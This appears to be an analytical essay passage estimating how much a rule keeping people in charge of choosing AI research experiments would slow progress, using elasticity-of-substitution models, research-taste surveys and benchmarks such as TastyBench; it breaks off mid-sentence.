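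The five researchers agreed that compute was scarce but disagreed widely about how much more a laboratory could do with what it had. The first and fifth saw little room for improvement. The third thought that smaller tests alone would cut the time experiments take by 90%.

Researchers told the interviewers that writing the code for a small experiment usually takes longer than running it, so faster coding by AI would let a laboratory run many more small experiments. Large experiments would gain less, partly because researchers have already removed most of the bugs at smaller scales.

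Some methods work only on large models. One interviewee cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested it only on the small models might have given up on it. The interviewee suggested looking for the smallest scale that still gives most of the information. This would partly solve the problem, but finding that scale can require some large runs.

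If the reply is right, human direction slows research proportionally more. Suppose smaller tests cut the wait in the worked example from 30 days to 10, and nothing else changes. The project then takes 18.25 days with people directing and 13.5 days with AI directing, so human direction makes it 35% longer instead of 14%. The slowdown would be larger still if running more small tests gave people more decisions to make.

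## Whether more thinking can make up for limited computing power

How much human direction slows AI research depends heavily on how much more a laboratory could learn from the compute it has, and Forethought's five interviewees disagreed about this. If more thinking can make up for limited compute, a laboratory that lets AI do all the thinking will get far ahead of one that waits for people. Otherwise, both will soon be waiting for the same experiments.

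Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily more of one input, such as thinking, can replace another, such as chips.

### The formula

The standard formula assumes that this elasticity stays constant, so economists call it a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

$$F=\left(a\,K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-a)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

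$K$ is experiment compute, $L$ is cognitive labour (all the thinking that people and AI systems put into research), and $F$ is the research input they produce together. $K$ and $L$ are multiples of today's amounts, so all three equal 1 today. The examples below assume that algorithmic progress speeds up in proportion to $F$. The weight $a$ measures how much compute matters at today's levels. If $a$ is one half, 1% more of either $K$ or $L$ raises $F$ by about half a percent.

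The elasticity $\sigma$ determines what happens further from the starting point. Below 1, compute and labour are complements, and a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research however much labour a laboratory adds. Above 1, they are substitutes, and there is no ceiling. At exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^aL^{1-a}$, the Cobb-Douglas case. There is no ceiling here either, but each doubling of labour multiplies research by less than two.

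Take the 900-fold increase in labour that the interviewees imagined, with compute fixed and equal weights. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponents are all $-1$, so

$$F=\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/900}\approx 2.$$

In the Cobb-Douglas case, $F$ is the square root of 900, which is 30.

| Elasticity | Research input with 900 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
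| 0.83 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 30 | None |

The interviewees typically guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, which corresponds to elasticities from 0.5 to about 0.93. People who disagree by a factor of ten about how much AI researchers would speed up progress may therefore disagree only modestly about the elasticity.

The elasticity can't be determined from everyday experience, because different values give nearly the same predictions when labour grows by small amounts. Quadrupling labour multiplies research input by 1.6 at an elasticity of 0.5, by 1.9 at 0.83 and by 2 at 1.

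### What four laboratories bought

The elasticity also describes how a company's purchases respond to prices. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by $\sigma$ percent. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used this relationship to estimate the elasticity for AI research. It used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and compute.

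Two ways of measuring compute gave opposite answers. With raw compute as the input, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace compute. At that value, 900 times the labour would give about 300 times the research input. With frontier-scale experiments as the input instead, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the laboratory can also run more of these experiments.

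The same purchases by a laboratory can support either the view that more thinking can make up for limited computing power or the view that it can't. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory's wages stay the same while compute gets ten times cheaper and the largest models get a hundred times bigger.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit of compute | $1 | $0.10 |
| Units in a frontier-scale experiment | 10 | 1,000 |
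| Price of a frontier-scale experiment | $10 | $100 |
| Units of compute bought per researcher | 10 | 900 |
| Frontier-scale experiments per researcher | 1 | 0.9 |

The implied elasticity depends on whether we count units of compute or frontier-scale experiments. The price of a unit of compute fell tenfold and the laboratory bought 90 times as much per researcher, which implies an elasticity of about 2. The price of a frontier-scale experiment rose tenfold, but the laboratory cut its purchases by only a tenth, apparently because it couldn't do without them. That implies an elasticity of about 0.05.

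So the result depends on whether researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu have better data for raw compute, which they give as a reason to prefer that version. For the other version, they argue that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but it changed it enormously.

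The data also have a serious gap, because nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went to research each year. The Information, a news outlet, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of possible frontier-scale experiments never changed. They warn that the frontier-scale estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio did change.

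The raw-compute estimate is also fragile, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. At 0.89, labour and compute are mild complements, and 900 times the labour gives about 15 times the research input.

Even perfect records from those years wouldn't show whether a researcher who thinks thirty times faster, or has much better research taste, could do with fewer chips, which is the most important question about human direction. The study treats all employees as equally skilled and assumes that AI did no research labour before 2025, so it can only show how companies substituted staff and chips for each other.

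### Why AI research might differ from a factory

Before this study, people who expected compute to limit AI progress often borrowed an elasticity from another industry. One widely used figure, 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, would cap the speed-up at five or six times. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, gives many reasons why such figures probably understate how much extra thinking could speed up AI progress.

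Some of the reasons concern how economists measure elasticities. Their studies usually cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply cognitive labour by thousands. Most studies also look at short periods. A factory that doubles its staff will have idle workers at first, but over the years it can reorganise to use them. Long-run estimates tend to be closer to 1. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research within days or weeks.

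Economists also measure what happens when a company hires more workers, but AI systems may become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as their company's best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. The survey is relevant to human choice of experiments because judgement about experiments is probably a large part of what makes the best researchers better.

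Another argument is that compute matters only for running experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. So the laboratory's effective compute would grow as algorithms improved.

One objection is that researchers need to test ideas near the frontier, which keeps moving. Forethought argues in response that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. Algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, as it should have if those experiments were the bottleneck.

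That is good evidence against an elasticity near zero but weak evidence against one of 0.5, because the number of researchers also grew greatly over the same period. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour would just about offset the loss of half the experiments.

Forethought also doubts these ceilings. Economists' estimates imply that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up algorithmic progress by at most 2 to 100 times, depending on the study. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 rather implausible, because such researchers could improve every part of the process at once and need only one route to better AI that uses little compute. It therefore thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This is a judgement informed by talking to AI researchers, and the most cautious of the five interviewees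 expected a much smaller speed-up.

### A company with one slow researcher

Every calculation so far has used equal weights, which assumes that a laboratory today has a balanced mix of compute and labour. A company would lack that balance if it had all of today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than an ordinary employee. With Bob's company as the starting point, equal weights and an elasticity of 0.7, the formula predicts that unlimited brilliant colleagues would make research only five times faster. That must be wrong, because real laboratories with the same chips already work far more than five times faster than Bob would.

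The weights are wrong because Bob has far more compute than he can use, so extra labour would help him enormously and extra compute hardly at all. The same error is possible for a real laboratory. At an elasticity of 0.5, 900 times the labour doubles research from a balanced start. The same increase multiplies research by 11 if the laboratory starts with a tenth of the balanced amount of labour, but raises it by only 10% if the laboratory starts with ten times that amount.

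Some signs suggest that laboratories are not very lopsided. They pay enormous salaries to good researchers, and those researchers keep asking for more chips, so both inputs still seem to be worth a lot. The split of spending roughly indicates how much each input contributes, since a company that minimises its costs should spend on each in proportion to how much it adds. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that about two thirds of research spending goes on compute. With that weight, 900 times the labour gives about 10 times the research input in the Cobb-Douglas case, down from 30.

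Compute for AI experiments has grown perhaps a hundred-million-fold since 2012, while labour has grown only by a factor of some thousands, so it would still be a strange coincidence if the two were in balance today. If they were strong complements, laboratories should have run far short of labour long ago, and more chips would have stopped helping. Measuring compute by the number of frontier-scale experiments it allows explains most of this discrepancy, because that number has grown far less. But the case for a tight compute limit then depends on the frontier-scale measure, for which the data are worse.

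### How much compute past ideas needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) checks more directly whether good ideas need large experiments. It lists 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the experiments in each improvement's original paper used.

Many of the 36 innovations had used very little computing power. About half would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half would have been possible with only eight H100 chips. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, trained all its models on a single machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the power of one H100. Nine of the 36 used almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the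 same mathematics and nobody had to train a model to prove that they worked. Some of those nine still needed many chips at once, because they were ways of dividing work among chips.

If this pattern holds, a laboratory with plenty of thinking but few chips could still make many discoveries. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also notes that his method exaggerates the effect of these limits, since researchers short of chips would have found ways to use fewer.

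But Barnett's figures leave out failed attempts, early exploration, and later work showing that an idea still helped in bigger models. Suppose a hundred teams each tried a different design on eight chips and only the Transformer worked. The Transformer paper would report only one team's compute, a hundredth of what the discovery took. Better research taste could save much of that compute, but only if someone could tell in advance which designs would fail.

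The need for compute is also growing. Compute use grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount. If that trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 would need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which is still far less than the leading companies use to train a model.

The algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale may also need the most compute to find and validate, according to University of Chicago research that Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence that pretraining became about 2.5 times more efficient each year at frontier scale, but only about 1.5 times at small scale.

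This could mean that algorithms will stop improving much if compute stops growing. It could also mean that researchers looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year, and that they might find different methods if chips became scarce. Cunningham and colleagues raise both possibilities, and the historical record can't show which is right, because compute grew throughout.

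### From faster researchers to faster progress

AI companies mostly report how much AI helps their staff, so the formula is also useful for turning a labour speed-up into a change in the pace of progress. In April 2026 Anthropic published a staff survey suggesting that its Mythos Preview model made employees about four times more productive. Ryan Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, works out what that would mean for the pace of progress.

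Greenblatt uses a Cobb-Douglas formula with a weight of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. Four times faster labour then makes algorithmic progress $4^{0.55}$, or about 2.15, times faster. But he attributes only two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms. The other third comes from bigger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. Overall progress therefore goes about

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 2.15+\tfrac{1}{3}\approx 1.75$$

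times faster. By the same method, doubling overall progress takes labour about 5.3 times faster. Greenblatt considers labour weights from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, and with those the fourfold speed-up gives anything from 1.3 to 2.1 times faster progress.

In this calculation, "four times faster" means that every employee gets done in one hour, meetings and thinking included, what would take four hours without AI. Having four times as many employees would be worth much less, because they would duplicate each other's work and need coordination. Doing last week's tasks four times faster is also a weaker claim, since people give AI many tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. Redwood Research doubted that Anthropic's staff were four times faster in the strict sense and estimated that they were about 1.55 times faster, which would make overall progress about 1.2 times faster.

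Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the speed of progress to the increase in research labour. She starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as the year before, and takes AI to be the main cause. Since better algorithms are only one source of progress, they must have been arriving about 2 to 3 times faster. If labour and compute are equally important in a Cobb-Douglas formula, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, and she estimates that labour sped up roughly 10 times.

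Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's figure. But surveys of this kind have overstated gains before, and Cotra's figure assumes an elasticity of 1, so it can't be evidence for that elasticity.

Her starting point is some evidence against the lowest elasticities. If extra labour alone made algorithmic progress 2.5 times faster, the elasticity would have to be at least 0.57 with equal weights, because an elasticity of 0.5 limits the speed-up to a factor of 2. This argument is much weaker if Anthropic's researchers also had more compute than the old trend would have given them, as Tadepalli's analysis of the company's spending suggests.

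### The models of autumn 2026

Economists have recently built larger models around the same question, mostly to study whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself with a fixed stock of chips. Parts of these models are also relevant to the separate question of how much human direction slows research.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the acceleration of AI research can sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if researchers became four times as productive over that time, which is probably too generous, the gain was about 9% per point. This is below the threshold, though the effect of AI ability on research productivity seems to be getting stronger.

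In their model, a shortage of experiment compute and a shortage of human labour can each weaken the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the existing evidence on substitution inconclusive.

Ho and Whitfill find that the weight given to compute may by itself decide whether the acceleration lasts. Most of their central estimates suggest that doubling research input more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, which would be enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. But if the supply of chips is fixed and compute gets two thirds of the weight, only a third of that return remains, and every central estimate is too low to sustain the acceleration.

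Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, concentrates on the work that only people can do. He divides research into tasks, some of which AI can perform, and assumes an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks. If people keep a share $h$ of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research capacity can rise to at most

$$h^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times what the people could do alone. With $h$ at 5% and an elasticity of zero between tasks, the ceiling is 20, the same as under Amdahl's law. At 0.61 it is about 2,200. People move all their effort onto the 5% of tasks they have kept, and a great abundance of AI work on the other 95% makes up for much of what is still missing. For instance, a researcher could give broad directions and let agents explore many versions of each idea.

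Amdahl's law may therefore greatly overstate how much human direction limits the supply of thinking. But the ceiling in Tadepalli's model normally rises because AI takes over more tasks, and an autonomy rule would stop that. In his model, if the human share never shrinks, any self-sustaining acceleration eventually ends, however efficient AI becomes. Without such a rule, the acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations. He leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so the true obstacles may be greater.

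Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes another limit, which neither more thinking nor more chips would directly remove. An improvement speeds up research only after it reaches a working successor model, and that takes time. Suppose a generation takes six months and each gain leads to one twice as large in the next generation. Then even with unlimited research effort, the extra progress can only double every six months. In Burtsev's model, the feedback can stay strong with a good deal of human participation, provided that people evaluate and integrate AI's contributions efficiently, without lengthening the cycle.

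Better evidence would not be very hard to collect. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, but from people who make these trade-offs every week.

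### What each elasticity implies for human direction

The earlier example of Amdahl's law, in which directing the research takes 5% of the original work, can also include a fixed stock of chips. If AI does its tasks 20 times faster, the laboratory has about 10 times its original cognitive labour when people direct the research and 20 times when AI directs it too. If AI does its tasks 100 times faster, the laboratory has about 17 times its original cognitive labour when people direct and 100 times when AI does.

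Putting these amounts of labour into the production function, with equal weights and compute fixed, shows how much faster progress would be without human direction:

| Elasticity | AI does its tasks 20 times faster | AI does its tasks 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.83 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 2.58 | 1.7 | 5.0 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, an autonomy rule would slow progress by about 5%, and better AI wouldn't increase the slowdown. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the slowdown grows with AI's speed, though much more slowly than the supply of thinking does. The slowdown comes close to what Amdahl's law predicts only if thinking replaces compute very easily. The evidence leans towards elasticities somewhat below 1, mainly because an elasticity near zero is hard to reconcile with past progress and the estimate of 2.58 doesn't hold when compute is priced differently.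 Such elasticities would put the ratio at very roughly 1.1 to 1.4 for a twentyfold speed-up.

These figures leave out any difference in research taste. An AI system that chose better experiments would in effect give the laboratory more chips. With 20 times the original labour, learning twice as much from each unit of compute would make progress 1.9 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5, but only 1.4 times as fast in the Cobb-Douglas case. So as compute becomes scarcer, the speed at which people choose experiments matters less and the quality of their choices matters more.

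## How much progress depends on picking the right experiments

Even if compute determines the pace of AI research, who chooses the experiments may still matter, because a lab short of chips has to turn down most of its ideas.

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar researcher gets insights from three of the ten and a very good researcher from two, so the superstar gets 50% more insights from the same chips. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they end up with much the same two insights.

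### A model of choosing

Imagine a large pool of possible experiments whose true values follow a bell curve, and a laboratory that can run only a tenth of them. The chooser gives each experiment a score, and the laboratory runs the top tenth. Let $r$ be the correlation between the scores and the true values, so that 0 means choosing at random and 1 means perfect judgement. The experiments that the laboratory runs then beat the pool's average by

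$$G = r\times\frac{\varphi(z)}{p}$$

standard deviations. Here $p$ is the share of experiments that the laboratory runs, $z$ is the cut-off score, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. When $p$ is a tenth, $z$ is 1.28 and $G$ is about $1.75r$. Raising $r$ from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore doubles the gain from the same compute, from 0.53 to 1.05 standard deviations.

The two choosers would look fairly similar from day to day. A chooser with a correlation of 0.3 picks the better of two random experiments about 60% of the time, compared with about 70% at a correlation of 0.6.

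| Share of ideas the laboratory can run | Gain at $r=0.3$ | Gain at $r=0.6$ | Gain at $r=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| One in 10 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 1.75 |
| One in 100 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.67 |

Better judgement helps more when compute is scarcer. Raising the correlation between an experiment's predicted and actual value from 0.3 to 0.6 improves the average experiment by 0.24 standard deviations if the laboratory can run half its ideas, and by 0.80 if it can run one in a hundred. Extra ideas are a poor substitute for judgement. A chooser at 0.3 would need about 1,700 ideas per experiment to match a chooser at 0.6 who has ten.

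The doubling slightly overstates the benefit, because it measures the gain over choosing at random. Laboratories discard changes that make a model worse, so even random experiments produce some improvement. If the average idea neither helps nor hurts and failures count as zero, raising $r$ from 0.3 to 0.6 multiplies the total yield by about 1.6 instead of 2.

### When a few experiments carry most of the value

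A few AI experiments are probably far more valuable than the rest. *AI research is a max-performance domain* argues that a researcher can fail at tens of projects a year and still succeed by producing a seminal work every few years.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, collect some public examples. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. In a public competition to train a similar model as fast as possible, a single human idea, Muon, cut training time by 21%. Muon is a new method for updating a model's weights during training, and developers have since used it on models with a trillion parameters. Two improvements from AI systems in the same competition saved about 1% each.

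A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, fits this kind of unevenness better. The table shows how much of the pool's total value a laboratory captures by running a tenth of the experiments. The logarithm has a standard deviation of 1 in the moderately uneven pool and 2 in the very uneven pool. The correlation $r$ is now with the logarithm of the value.

| Chooser | Moderately uneven pool | Very uneven pool |
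|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 10% |
| $r=0.3$ | 16% | 25% |
| $r=0.6$ | 25% | 47% |
| Perfect | 39% | 76% |

Doubling the correlation now multiplies the yield by about 1.5 in the first pool and 1.9 in the second, so the better chooser has a larger advantage when the value is more concentrated in a few experiments.

When a few experiments produce most of the progress, it is also harder to tell which researchers choose well. Suppose 1% of an average researcher's experiments are big successes, compared with 2% of a better researcher's. After a hundred experiments each, the average researcher still has a 39% chance of having at least as many big successes as the better one. A laboratory might need years of results to tell the two apart, and by then both researchers and the field will have changed.

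Choosing experiments well matters less when tests are quick and use little compute. Karpathy's agent could run about 680 failed tests because each one took about five minutes on one chip. Cunningham and Shetty expect pretraining to be harder for agents, since it takes a lot of time and money to learn whether a change works at scale. At the success rate of Karpathy's agent, a laboratory would run 35 tests for each useful change, which is far too many if each test is a frontier-scale experiment.

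The selection model also takes the pool of ideas as given, but a chooser can't pick Muon if nobody has thought of it. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, improvements are like apples on a tree, and agents quickly pick the low ones but can't reach the high ones. Once the low ones are gone, running more of the same agents adds little, and the laboratory does best to go back to paying people. If this is right, a rule requiring human direction would do little to slow the search for deep ideas, since laboratories would use people for it anyway. The rule would slow the search more as each new generation of agents became able to find deeper ideas.

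### How much better the best researchers are

There is little direct evidence on how much research taste differs, so forecasters have asked researchers to guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) ran the survey of eight researchers that Forethought cites and reported it in *Takeoff Forecast*. They asked friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare a company of top researchers with one of median researchers. The median answer was a 6.25-fold difference, and Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute a factor of 3.25 to choosing experiments.

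Real companies already employ some of their best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland count only half of the overall gap by taking its square root, which reduces it from 6.25 to 2.5. The same adjustment reduces the 3.25 for choosing experiments to about 1.8.

Differences in pay may overstate how much researchers differ in ability. Superstar researchers earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, but Epoch AI points out that small differences in ability can produce big differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and extra staff can't replace it. A researcher who is twice as good could be worth far more than twice the salary to a company with a billion users.

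### Taste in the AI Futures model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model (2025)*, an update of the same forecasters' earlier work, is the most detailed attempt to turn such guesses into a forecast. It multiplies research taste by how fast a company completes experiments, so doubling either has the same effect. Taste includes setting research directions and learning from results as well as selecting experiments.

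The model assumes that human taste follows a lognormal distribution, with a researcher at the 99.9th percentile getting 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Each standard deviation of taste therefore multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5. A survey of 12 people somewhat supports the shape of this curve within the human range, though one of the model's developers advises treating it with great caution.

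AI systems replace the researchers whose taste is worse than theirs, and the company's overall taste is the average across everyone who is choosing. From these assumptions one can work out how much a company gains from AI systems of a given standard:

| AI system's taste compared with the company's researchers | Gain in the company's average taste |
|---|---|
| Median | 1.1 times |
| 90th percentile | 1.6 times |
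| 99.9th percentile | 3.4 times |

The gain starts small because at first the AI systems replace only the weakest choosers.

Critics doubt that a company's taste is the average of its members' taste. The few best researchers set directions for many others, so their taste should count for much more than their share of the staff. If the best people already decided how all the experiment compute was used, an AI system with equally good taste would add nothing by choosing experiments. If they controlled half of it and average staff controlled the rest, the gain would be about 1.5 times instead of 3.4 times. Large companies are probably somewhere in this range, since senior people choose the broad direction but junior researchers choose many of the small tests.

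The developers accepted the point. They had meant to replace the average with something better but hadn't yet done so, and a full treatment would need to track how much experiment compute each person or AI system controls. The model also leaves out the possibility that people and AI systems choose experiments better together than either does alone.

The model's developers project AI taste by assuming that it rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows by a given factor. They estimated this rate from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various other measures. Better taste leads to better AI, which in turn has better taste. If taste improves quickly enough, this loop can make each doubling of the research speed-up take less time than the last, even without extra chips or faster coding.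 The developers call this a taste-only singularity.

This happens if taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find, as it does in 38% of the simulations. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste were improving. An autonomy rule would interrupt this feedback, because human taste doesn't improve with each new model. In the simulations where the feedback is strong, the slowdown from the rule would grow rapidly.

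The 38% summarizes the developers' uncertainty, and they say only some of the model's inputs rest on data. The upper end is especially speculative, because extending the human curve to nine standard deviations above the median implies experiments about 50 times as valuable as a median researcher's, and nobody knows whether such experiments exist. The model does cap taste, which slows the growth somewhat.

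A large acceleration may not require AI with superhuman taste in choosing experiments. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out superhuman taste, and most of its simulations still reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. But the forecast assumes that AI takes over almost all research, so it doesn't describe what would happen if people kept choosing the experiments.

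### TastyBench

*TastyBench* was an early attempt to measure research taste in language models. It tests whether a model can predict which of two papers gathered citations faster, on the theory that researchers quickly cite work that helps them make progress.

The test uses 38 papers from early 2024 about improving mathematics, coding and reasoning through reinforcement learning. A language model reduces each abstract to its core idea and leaves out the results. The model under test then compares the ideas in pairs and picks the project a researcher should pursue. These choices are converted into a ranking using Elo, the rating system from chess. The model's score is the correlation between this ranking and the papers' citation rates over their first 15 months.

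Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and some weaker open models all did badly. Telling them that only citations mattered made no real difference, and longer summaries of the methods didn't help much either. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.525 when it could read each paper's whole introduction and methods section, which often contain hints about how well the idea worked. The benchmark's creators concluded that these models didn't have superhuman taste, but declined to conclude that their taste was worse than humans'.

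They were right to be careful, since no person has taken the test and experts might do just as badly. Peer reviewers can separate weak papers from average ones, but their scores do little to predict which good papers will become great, and the test includes only papers with at least 20 citations. When one conference had two committees review the same papers, the second rejected about half of those the first had accepted. Authors do better at ranking their own papers, perhaps because they know things that aren't in the abstract.

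Papers by famous authors and by teams with a lot of compute also get more citations. Because every paper in the test was published, the test provides almost no evidence of whether a model can spot an experiment that will fail, which is most of the job of choosing experiments at a laboratory. The models tested are also a year old.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) uses a better measure. It compares pairs of ideas with the same research goal by which one won on more benchmarks. This is closer to what a laboratory wants to know, although these ideas also come from published papers.

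### Taste that goes stale

All these estimates treat taste in experiments as a fixed ability. A competing account treats it as a stock, like capital, that researchers build up by watching experiments and lose as the field moves on. For example, a researcher who learned in 2023 which changes helped the models of that time has intuitions about a kind of model that nobody trains any more.

In the simplest version, a chooser learns an amount $e$ from each experiment, sees $X$ experiments a month, and loses a fraction $\delta$ of the stock every month. Taste then settles at

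$$T=\frac{eX}{\delta}.$$

More chips let a laboratory run more experiments, and those experiments also improve the judgment of whoever chooses the next ones. A laboratory that is short of chips will therefore find it hard to make up for the shortage by choosing better experiments.

On this account, thinking harder is a weak substitute for new results. Someone with perfect judgement who picks the best of 10 random proposals gets one about 1.5 standard deviations above average. The best of 100 is about 2.5 above average, and the best of 1,000 only about 3.2. Real reasoning should do better, because a researcher can improve a proposal instead of drawing a new one, but the returns probably still shrink until new results come in. Training an AI system on textbooks, old laboratory notes and interviews with experts would give it a large initial stock of knowledge, but that would become outdated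 too.

This is a good argument against expecting AI taste to improve quickly on a fixed supply of chips, but a much weaker one for expecting people to keep up. People and AI systems in the same laboratory have the same experiments to learn from, so which of them improves faster depends on how many results each can take in and how much each learns from a result. A person can follow a few projects closely. Copies of an AI system could share the results of every experiment in the company, and developers could train it to predict the outcomes of tens of thousands of past experiments, more than any person could work through. If agents also make the field move faster, $\delta$ rises and people's intuitions go out of date sooner.

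### How large the gain could be

For an AI system about as good as a laboratory's best researchers, the estimates range from no gain to about 3.4 times, depending mostly on how much those researchers already decide. The survey of eight suggests 1.8 times, and doubling the correlation in the selection model gives 1.5 to 2. This rough agreement isn't very reassuring, because the correlations were only illustrative and the other numbers come from guesses by a few people, some of them the forecasters' friends.

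Replacing many human choosers with copies of one AI system could also cancel the gain, because the copies would share the same blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that this loss of diversity would cut the pace of research by between 5% and about 75%. Applied to their factor of 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, that gives 0.6 to 2.4 times today's pace. Far above the human range, at the limits of intelligence, they expect a gain of at least a thousandfold from choosing experiments alone. They argue that returns to skill don't seem to shrink among the best people and that humans are unlikely to be near the limit. This is reasonable but gives little support for any particular number.

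Existing tests are too small to narrow this down. With 38 papers, chance can easily move a TastyBench score by 0.3 in either direction, which is the whole difference between the two choosers in the selection model. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 chose the proposal researchers preferred in 60% of them, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If researchers' preferences were a perfect guide to value, that result would fit a correlation anywhere from 0 to about 0.6. They are an imperfect guide, since experienced researchers agree with one another only an estimated 77% of the time, even on pairs selected for confident judgements.

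It takes roughly 350 pairs of experiments per chooser to reliably distinguish one who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time. Running both experiments in every pair would be expensive at any scale that matters to a frontier laboratory. It would be cheaper to start by having people and AI systems predict the results of experiments that laboratories have already finished, including the many failures that were never published.

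## Whether AI systems now choose experiments better than researchers do

If AI systems choose worse experiments than people do, a laboratory that lets them choose will learn less from its chips, and its research may slow down. Ranking tests such as TastyBench can't show who chooses better, because they compare descriptions of research without running any of it. In other tests, AI systems work on real research problems, and their performance ranges from far better than people's to useless, depending largely on how much of the problem people had defined beforehand.

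### The next step in an investigation

Anthropic has compared Claude models with its own researchers on the small, day-to-day choices in research. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour. Various Claude models then read the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion.

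There were 129 of these moments. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so the 64% figure doesn't show that Mythos Preview chooses better than researchers. As a check, the company repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

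Neither figure means much without the other. If a model were exactly as good as the researchers, with good and bad choices scattered at random for both, it would win 87.5% of the comparisons on the worst quarter of the researchers' choices, because most choices are better than those. On the best quarter, it would win only 12.5%.

To estimate how a real model would do overall, one has to know how often researchers go astray. If they do so in a share $w$ of moments and choose well in the rest, the model wins

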